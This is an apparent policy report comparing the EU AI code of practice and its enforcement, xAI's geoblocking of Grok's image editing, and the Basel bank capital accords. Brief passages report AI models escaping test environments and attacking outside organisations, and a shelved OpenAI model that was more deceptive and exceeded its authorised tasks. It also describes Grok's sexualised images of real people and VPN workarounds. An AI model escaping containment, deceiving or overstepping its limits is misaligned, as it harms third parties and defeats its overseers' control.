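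Signatories to the safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, promise to write down in advance how they will measure risk and how much they will accept. They must examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. They then test the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as their own staff. If the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they must reduce it before going ahead. They also protect the model against theft, send the AI Office a report on it, and report serious incidents.

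Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This should raise the standard over time without a new law, because a test that was good enough in 2025 may be out of date by 2027. Signatories must also keep evaluating a model throughout its life.

However, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so the code standardises how companies measure risk more than how much they accept. Suppose two developers run the same test and find that their models help novices complete 30% of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. If one set its limit at 25% and the other at 40%, the first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model.

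Signing the GPAI Code of Practice makes compliance easier for a company. The European Commission treats the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

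Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. A European Commission list of companies that signed the whole code has 28 names. The number isn't very informative, because many signatories are small businesses that don't build frontier models. It is more useful to look at the leading developers:

| Chapters signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
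| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Developers that signed nothing must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in another way, as xAI does for transparency and copyright. The lack of Chinese signatories is an obstacle to making the code a common standard, because an American company that signs can't assume that DeepSeek will run the same tests, even if EU law requires DeepSeek to do something similar for the European market.

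### Enforcement since August 2026

For the code's first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with developers. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

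The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler considers the requests a clear change from the earlier, very cooperative approach. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn when a company has skipped tests and left that out of its documents.

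Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the safety questions cover how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

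Two accidents made these questions urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the safety chapter almost a year earlier.

On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

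OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or a recall.

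An investigation may fail because of the Act's research exemption. Both accidents happened during testing, and several lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The code's safety chapter gives this view some support, since signatories agree to evaluate their models throughout the life cycle, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

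Even a recall would have a limited effect on the race. The Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but the developer could keep selling it in the United States and Asia. The American export controls of June 2026 had a wider effect because Anthropic withdrew its models from all users. A developer that faced an EU recall could probably block only European users, much as Anthropic did with its web app for 71 days.

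### Has the code changed how companies test?

There is little public evidence that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has changed how developers test or release their models. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are putting it into practice, and that its discussions with them were meant to improve how they handle risk. But the Commission helped create the code and has an interest in its success. Better evidence would be the tests each developer ran before and after signing, and the launches it postponed because of the results.

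The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that signatories could still fail to contain their models, but not that the code was useless, because there might have been more accidents without it. The AI Office's complaint about missing information is better evidence of the code's effect. If a year of cooperation hadn't produced adequate documents on security and testing, it is hard to be confident that it produced much better tests.

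Smaller developers seem to have changed their documentation only slightly. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the AI Act and found very few. Most were claims that a model complied or that its users were responsible for complying, and some developers said the Act didn't apply to them. This is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, which have large legal departments and publish most of their safety documents elsewhere.

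OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own policies for testing dangerous capabilities before the code existed. A new report to Brussels may therefore describe tests they would have run anyway, and so far the code has probably changed documentation more than testing. If the code did lead to an additional test, the benefit could easily extend beyond Europe.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will determine whether developers take the code seriously. An order to run a missing test would reveal more than a fine for late documents. If the developer then changed the model in every country, the order would have had an effect outside the EU.

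### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

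OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra everywhere, citing a reason connected to the model's safety. Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, went on sale in some countries before others. GovAI's method would probably not count the cancellation as a delay, because there was no American release to compare with a European one. Yet the cancellation is a much better example than the staggered release of what a shared standard is supposed to achieve.

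No government had put GPT-6.1 Astra in a forbidden risk category. OpenAI applied its own standard, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company had strong commercial reasons to launch, since a shelved model earns no revenue. This weakens the claim that companies in a race hold back only when the law makes them.

Regulation may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision. The company had signed a code that obliges it to set limits on risk and respect them, and the Commission had publicly threatened recalls only weeks before. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack. None of the public explanations mentions EU law, but the company may have had other reasons that it kept private. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can hold a model back without a legal ban, but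 weaker evidence that it would do so without government scrutiny.

OpenAI's restraint was also brief, as it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That may be how a safety standard should work, if OpenAI used the extra weeks to correct the faults. But OpenAI wrote the standard and can relax it, and its rivals don't have to follow it. If a competitor had launched an equally deceptive model in October, OpenAI would have lost customers by waiting, and the public would have faced much the same danger from that model.

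## Grok's image editing: one product under different national bans

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from users in every country. In response to a scandal over its chatbot Grok in January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted only some of Grok's image tools everywhere and restricted others just where the law required it. Switching off a product or feature only for users in some countries is called geoblocking.

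### Three million images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network, X, gave users a feature for editing real photographs, according to an Independent article on Newswav. Anyone could ask Grok in a few words to undress the person in a photo or put them in a bikini, and the result appeared on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Grok made about 4.6 million images over the 11 days studied, so the sample implies that roughly 3 million were sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains. About 23,000 of these seemed to show children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, but its estimate covered only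 nine days and left out men and children.

The centre did not look at the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had agreed, or people who don't exist. Even if only a tenth showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

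Better safeguards could have prevented many of the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle believes xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI's rivals did not follow it, although its choices sound like a race to deploy. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot marketed as sexually permissive, according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

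### What X restricted, and where

On 9 January Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app remained free. Critics accused Musk of making money from the abuse instead of stopping it. The company justified the restriction by saying it could hold paying users accountable.

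Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The EU was also examining whether X had broken its online safety rules.

Late on 14 January, X announced two new restrictions, quoted in full in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The first, which applied to all users, stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The second stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

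If both restrictions had worked as announced, the first would have protected people even in countries with no relevant law. The second would have left the feature available outside the countries that banned it, so a national ban could shift its use to other countries without ending it.

| Start | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Subscribers only, for image tools on X | Worldwide |
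| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing by the Grok account | Worldwide |
| 14 January | No generating of real people in revealing clothing on X | Where illegal |
| August | No "nudification", and stricter moderation of editing requests | Minnesota |

When Associated Press reporters tried the tools the next morning on a free account, they could still reach the image editor through an "Edit image" button on X and through Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could also be used to generate images of people in bikinis. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said the separate app reportedly still undressed real people.

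X had promised a worldwide restriction only on the Grok account, which people use by mentioning it in a post, and they could still reach the same image tools in other ways. Malaysian regulators found that X's measures were "not done in totality" and kept their block in place. The Philippines announced its own block within hours of X's statement, according to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026).

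The head of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre described two other weaknesses of the geoblock in Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026). Users could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. It also depended on where the user was, so a ban in the victim's country did not stop users elsewhere. If ten strangers in ten countries want to undress a photo of a woman in Dublin, and three of those countries have a ban, the strangers in the other seven can still do it, even if Ireland has a ban too.

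### Why did X restrict anything worldwide?

The law is the obvious explanation for the geoblock, because X explicitly tied it to places where the images were illegal. It explains the worldwide restriction on editing less well. X could presumably have geoblocked editing too, so the cost of a second version of the product probably wasn't the reason for the worldwide restriction.

Losing access to Indonesia and Malaysia doesn't explain it either, since a local restriction might have satisfied both governments. A threat from the app stores would fit better, because Musk would have lost users in almost every country if Apple and Google had removed Grok and X. Twenty-eight civil society groups asked them to do so, but the groups sent their letters on 14 January, the day of X's announcement, which was probably too late to be the main cause.

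Public anger clearly mattered, though perhaps mostly because it pushed governments to act. The company at first answered journalists' questions with "legacy media lies", and Musk called the campaign against the images an "excuse for censorship". The subscription rule followed a week of outrage and official warnings, while the tougher restrictions came only after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators had opened formal investigations. But all this happened within days, so the order of events is weak evidence of causation.

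Private lawsuits are another possible reason, because a victim may be able to sue even where no law bans the tool. Families in Arkansas and a British lawmaker have since sued xAI. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *xAI TRO Response*.

The most likely explanation is that xAI faced pressure from many directions at once and could not satisfy all of it country by country. An EU risk category was not part of that pressure, because the AI Act did not yet ban tools of this kind. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but sexual images are not among the four dangers the chapter singles out. The EU's law on online platforms may have contributed, but the case is not evidence that the AI Act's categories spread abroad.

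### A special version for Minnesota

Minnesota later produced clearer evidence of what a ban can do. On 7 May 2026 it enacted the first US state law against "nudification" technology, which legislators passed by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). From 1 August, the law barred websites and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts if the original photo did not show them. The state could fine a company $500,000 per violation.

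xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricted free speech. Its complaint said that the company would have "no practical choice but to restrict" image editing once the law applied, as Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* reported. xAI later said that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. Its filters also stepped in over 10% more often when people there asked for edits, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

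Companies rarely say so plainly why they changed a product. xAI had a motive to exaggerate the law's effects, because it wanted the court to see them as harmful, but it also had good reason to fear the fines. It seems to have changed Grok only in the state that threatened to fine it.

xAI still had something to disable in August, which is awkward because X had announced a worldwide restriction on such edits in January. The January controls may still have had gaps. xAI may also have blocked harmless requests in Minnesota to be safe, since its lawyers argued that the law could cover some consensual images. The size of the fine would justify a lot of caution. If users in the state asked for 100,000 edits and the filters missed 0.1% of them, the company could owe $50 million for 100 illegal images.

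A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If xAI turned the features back on in Minnesota after that ruling, that would be strong evidence that it had turned them off because of the law.

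xAI told the appeals court that its image tool already had "rigorous protections" and that some users were evading them. In July it had sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was its first case against a user, and xAI was itself facing lawsuits that blamed the company for such images, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out.

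### The EU's ban

In the EU, both the company and the user can be responsible. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which was added to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, has applied since 2 December 2026.

A European Union amendment bans AI that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations.

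In the first case, the system is intended to make such material, so an app that advertises undressing people is illegal unless it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture.

The other situation concerns general tools such as Grok. Offering one is illegal if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include removing explicit images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also plan for people who try to get around the safeguards. A filter that users could defeat just by rewording a request would probably not be adequate.

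The rule for users is narrower, because it applies only to those who intend to make the forbidden material. A designer who uses a badly protected tool for ordinary work doesn't break it, even if the tool produces a nude image by accident. The Act mainly covers people who use AI in their work, so a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo is mostly a matter for criminal law.

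The ban does not apply to some of the images that caused outrage in January. It excludes realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so it would usually still allow Grok to put a woman in a bikini. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", which could include many bikini pictures. If xAI did only what this ban requires, Grok would have fewer restrictions in Europe than X promised in January to apply worldwide.

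According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for small companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. Under the Minnesota law, a single image could cost it $500,000. The EU is also putting pressure on the larger companies that small apps often depend on to reach their users. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

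The new category came eleven months after the images began to spread. Even so, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed it and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its bans.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing laws. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services. X never assessed Grok in its three annual reports, and in one it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation. The AI Act also relies heavily on companies to assess themselves, so the new ban could have the same problem unless officials test the products.

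### Would a common ban have closed the gap?

A ban in every country would have mostly stopped people from using VPNs to get around it, because a VPN helps a user in France only if Grok still offers the feature in another country. One large country outside the agreement would be enough to bring the problem back, although fewer people would go to that trouble than used the feature when they only had to type a few words on X.

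A well-written ban can also handle separate apps. The EU ban applies to the AI system, so a company can't comply by closing one route to it and leaving another open. Violations are easy to find, too. The Associated Press found in one morning, using only a free account, that X's controls were incomplete. Inspectors in any country could do the same, which is far simpler than checking how a developer tested a frontier model.

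Openly available models are much harder to control because developers can't take back downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards on their own computers. The EU ban partly allows for this. The original provider of a general model is not breaking the law if the model can produce the forbidden material only after significant technical changes, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the model. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, supports safeguards with continuous monitoring but warns against rules that would endanger open-source development.

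A common ban would therefore do little to stop someone with technical skills and a strong motive. It could still prevent a great deal of abuse, because Grok let ordinary users of a huge social network undress a stranger in a photo with almost no effort. Most of them would probably not have installed and modified a model to do the same thing.

The NYU centre uses the Grok affair to argue for common rules across borders, and few kinds of AI would be easier to agree on. Indonesia, Brazil, India, Britain and California all objected within about two weeks. Even so, laws differ in what they prohibit. The EU law allows tools with adequate safeguards, Minnesota's imposes a fine for each image, and the American Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people for publishing such images but does not ban the tools that make them.

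Free speech law could be a more lasting obstacle in the United States. If xAI wins its case against Minnesota, American lawmakers may be unable to ban the tools as broadly as that state did, even with almost unanimous support. An international ban would then need narrower wording, or would have to proceed without the United States, where xAI is based.

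## Basel bank capital rules: an international system of risk categories since 1988

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s and tried the solution that supporters of a universal AI standard now propose. They sorted bank assets into common risk categories and set a minimum capital requirement based on them.

The requirement concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and past profits. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors lose anything. But shareholders expect higher returns than depositors, so a bank with less capital can usually lend more cheaply. If a regulator demanded more capital, its banks therefore risked losing business to foreign banks with lenient regulators. Every country had a reason to keep its requirement low, although the failure of a large bank could hurt them all.

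The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on common capital rules in July 1988. It had members from 12 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany. The two aims of *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) were to make the banking system safer and to reduce "competitive inequality among international banks". Each member promised to put the accord into national rules, though it is not a treaty. The committee also sent it to supervisors around the world to encourage them to do the same, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version.

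### How the first accord worked

Each type of asset has a risk weight, and a bank needs capital worth at least 8% of its total risk-weighted assets. The main weights were 0, 20, 50 and 100%, and national regulators could also use 10% for some public bodies and government securities.

| Asset worth 100 | Weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bond issued by a rich country's government | 0% | 0 |
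| Loan to a bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| Loan to a company | 100% | 8 |

A bank with 100 of each of the four asset types has 400 of assets but a risk-weighted total of 170, so it needs 13.6 of capital, or 8% of that total. If it swaps its company loans for government bonds, it needs only 5.6.

The accord set risk categories and a precise minimum capital ratio, and national supervisors checked the banks. It had no international penalty for a country that ignored it. Banks had time to adjust, since the minimum was 7.25% at the end of 1990 and rose to the full 8% at the end of 1992. EU banks adopted the rules at the beginning of 1993, according to *The impact of Basel I capital regulation on bank deposits and loans* (Schmitz, 2005).

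The categories were crude, and the Basel Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements". For lending to governments and banks, a "rich country" mostly meant a member of the OECD, a club of industrialised economies. South Korea joined in December 1996, which cut the risk weight of a long-term loan to a Korean bank from 100% to 20%. Less than a year later the country needed an international rescue. Government bonds had a weight of zero partly because governments wrote the rules. EU law still gave Greek bonds that weight in 2012, when private investors lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

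### Did banks hold more capital?

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the evidence for the Basel Committee, reports that average capital at large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The average was already above the 8% minimum in 1988, so the minimum mattered most to the weaker banks.

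It is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the accord. All the large economies adopted it at about the same time, which left no good comparison group. *Capital requirements and bank behavior* (2008) points out that Congress passed a tough banking law three years after the accord, and that their effects are difficult to separate. De Bondt and Prast note in *Bank capital ratios in the 1990s* that many countries also set their own requirements on top of the common minimum. As late as 2005, Van Roy wrote in *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks’ capital ratios* that very little was known about how banks outside the United States had reacted.

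Britain provides some of the better evidence, because its regulator set a separate minimum for each bank. In *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour*, Ediz, Michael and Perraudin (1998) used confidential supervisory data from 1989 to 1995 to study how British banks responded when they came close to their minimums. These banks raised their capital ratios by more than their usual behaviour would predict, mostly by adding capital, and they didn't systematically move out of company loans. This suggests that the requirement changed what banks did, at least where a national supervisor enforced it.

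A bank can comply by adding capital or by lending less. Suppose it has 6 of capital and 100 of company loans, a ratio of 6%. It can reach 8% by raising another 2 of capital or by cutting its lending to 75. Some economists suspected that American banks had cut lending to meet the 1992 deadline and so worsened a recession, a hypothesis that Blum and Hellwig (1995) discuss. Raghavan reports in *BIS study confirms some perceptions of Basle accord* that the review by Jackson and her colleagues also found that banks may have lent less where new capital was too expensive. AI developers would have a similar choice, since a company can avoid the cost of testing a product by dropping it.

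### Whom did the rules favour?

Some scholars think fair competition was mostly a cover for national interests. By the late 1980s Japanese banks made more than a third of all international loans, and American and British banks complained that Japan's lenient rules let these rivals lend too cheaply. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians were caught between voters, who wanted safer banks after the debt crisis of 1982, and the banks, which objected that stricter rules at home would help their foreign competitors. An international standard satisfied both groups by passing some of the cost to Japanese banks.

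The negotiations fit this account quite well. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard. Banks from other countries wanted to do business in New York and London, so their governments had a strong reason to join a wider agreement that they could help write.

Japan won an important concession. Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares bought cheaply long before, and the accord let banks count 45% of the unrecorded gains on such shares as capital. A bank that had paid 100 for shares now worth 300 could count 90 of the 200 gain. Under the 8% capital requirement, that 90 would support 1,125 of company loans if the bank also had enough core capital. One member country opposed counting anything except shareholders' equity and published reserves as capital.

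Investors evidently expected Japanese banks to do well under the accord. In 1996 the economist John Wagster examined how bank shares moved on 19 occasions leading up to it. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, and he concluded that the accord had failed to put banks from different countries on an equal footing. However, share prices reflect what investors expected, not what the accord went on to do, and some of the gain may have come from the enormous boom in Japanese shares at the time.

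The concession later hurt the banks it was meant to help. Tokyo's stock market fell by more than 60% from the end of 1989 to the summer of 1992. If the shares in the example fell from 300 to 120, the bank could count only 9 of capital instead of 90, enough to support about 113 of company loans. Japanese banks' position abroad weakened in the 1990s, but the crash and their bad property loans make it hard to credit the accord with evening out competition.

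So the critics are probably right about the motives of the United States and Britain, but it is less clear that they are right about who gained. A worldwide AI standard would raise the same suspicion.

### Riskier assets with the same label

A broad category gives a bank a reason to choose the riskiest assets within it. The 1988 rules gave a loan to a solid company and a loan to a struggling one the same risk weight. Suppose the first earns 0.5 a year for every 100 lent, and the second earns 2 after average losses. The bank must hold 8 of capital against each, so the safe loan returns about 6% on that capital and the risky one 25%.

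Banks could also sell assets that needed more capital than their real risk justified. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to solid companies and 100 to struggling ones. In a bad year it would lose 1 on the first group and 10 on the second, which its 16 of capital would cover. If it sells the solid loans to investors, it needs only 8 of capital. If it keeps only that much, its official capital ratio stays the same, but its losses in a bad year would exceed its capital because it could still lose 10 on the remaining loans.

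Jackson and colleagues asked whether banks had weakened the accord by taking more risk within a weighting band or by rearranging assets to need less capital. The problem was serious enough that the Basel Committee decided in 1999 to replace the accord. Banks could also avoid holding capital against promises to lend. A bank needed 4 of capital for a two-year promise to lend 100 to a company, but none for a promise of up to one year, so it could avoid holding the 4 by offering a 364-day promise and renewing it.

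The second accord, Basel II (2004), had finer categories. The risk weight of a loan to a company could now depend on the company's credit rating, from 20% for the best to 150% for the worst. A bank therefore needed between 1.6 and 12 of capital for a loan of 100. The categories now matched the risk more closely, but the system depended on rating agencies, and companies usually pay the agencies that rate them.

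Basel II also let large banks use their own statistical models, with a supervisor's approval. The bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much it would lose if that happened, and a formula turned these figures into a capital requirement. Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, but a low estimate also saves them money by reducing the capital they must hold.

In 2013 the committee tested how closely the banks' models agreed by asking 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences between the models could move a typical capital ratio of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. These banks had experienced risk departments and years of data. AI developers have no such data on misuse of a new model, so they would probably disagree by much more.

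After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to limit how banks could use their own models. Basel III, which the committee agreed in stages from 2010, requires a bank to have capital worth at least 3% of its assets, regardless of their risk weights. In 2017 the committee noted a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the final version of the British rules. It responded with an output floor, which stops a bank's models from reducing its weighted total below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give (PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* describes the British version). If a bank's weighted total were 1,000 under the standard weights and 500 under its models, it would have to use 725, and its minimum capital would rise from 40 to 58. Britain will also require banks to stop using their own models for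 property loans that are repaid from rent.

A similar floor could be useful for AI. The Oxford risk tiers, for example, would rely on developers' numerical estimates of harm. A regulator could let a low estimate reduce a developer's duties but still require a minimum set of tests for every model above a certain amount of training compute. Developers would then gain less from an optimistic forecast.

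### Checking the countries

For more than 20 years nobody systematically checked whether countries had copied the rules correctly. In 2012 the Basel Committee began to publish reviews of members' regulations by teams of experts from other member countries. The reviewers compare a country's regulations with the international text and grade them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

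The committee was willing to embarrass powerful members. In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU let banks hold less capital against some risks than the standard required. The threat of a bad grade seems to have some effect, since several countries corrected their rules during their reviews. This is one of the more encouraging findings for jurisdictional certification.

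But a bad grade carries no penalty. The EU kept its discount for loans to small businesses, one of the departures from the Basel rules that reviewers had criticised. The reviews mainly cover the wording of national rules, so a country can get a good grade even if its supervisors are timid about enforcing them. An organisation that certified states on AI would have to check enforcement too, as the aviation audits do.

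### Waiting for the United States

The most recent dispute concerns the last big part of Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks need for the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The committee adopted them in January 2016 and revised them in 2019. Its members were supposed to start applying them in January 2022, but the committee delayed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have introduced them, but the United States still had no final rule at the beginning of December 2026.

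American regulators have eased their proposed capital rules since 2023. Their proposal that year would have raised capital requirements by about 16% for the banks it covered, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks fought hard against both. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2023 version and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These aim to lower large banks' capital requirements, but banks still asked for further changes, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), puts the reduction at about 5%.

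Other governments didn't want their banks to face the new rules alone. The EU had planned to start in January 2025 but postponed the trading rules twice, by a year each time. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025) announced the second delay. In it, Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, promised that the EU would not take part in a "race-to-the-bottom" and said the delay was necessary because other major jurisdictions were late.

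The law did not allow a third delay, so the EU found another way to relieve its banks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in June, keeps the rules' January 2027 start date but offsets the rise in banks' capital requirements until the end of 2029. If the new method would raise a bank's capital requirement for trading from 10 to 12, the bank can multiply the result by about 0.83 and return to 10. The Commission named uncertainty in the United States as a main reason. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had three months to object and could extend that period by three more.

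In January 2025 Britain also postponed its whole Basel III package by a year, to January 2027, partly to learn what the United States would do under Donald Trump, the journalists White and Tabahriti report. That July it postponed its rules on banks' own trading models until 2028 because of the American delay, according to the financial magazine IFR (2025).

| | New trading rules in early December 2026 |
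|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | In force |
| EU | Due in January 2027, with extra cost offset until the end of 2029 |
| Britain | Due in January 2027; banks' own models in January 2028 |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026; no final rule |

The United States may soon settle the question. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year. The rules may not take effect soon after a vote. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out that the March proposal set no deadline, and that without one a bank's risk department struggles to get money to prepare.

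While they waited, regulators also copied each other's concessions. One of the new rules tests whether a bank's model predicts its actual trading profits and losses. The EU decided that for three years it would use the test only for monitoring, citing other jurisdictions that had made it non-binding. In the same month, the Bank of England proposed extending its own monitoring period from one year to three, to support "international alignment". Even so, British regulators have struggled to match the American changes, according to *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026). Each concession may be sensible, and some fix technical faults. But if every regulator matches the others' relaxations and few match their stricter rules, the common standard gets weaker even if nobody leaves it.

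This weakens the case that shared categories can end a race. After almost four decades of cooperation, one country's hesitation was enough to make two others delay or soften rules they had helped write. Their stated reasons suggest an assurance game, in which each country would act if it could count on the others to do the same. Canada and Japan still went ahead, and the EU has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025, so it would be wrong to conclude that the whole system has failed. The dispute is over a few percent of capital at banks that must all still meet the old minimum.

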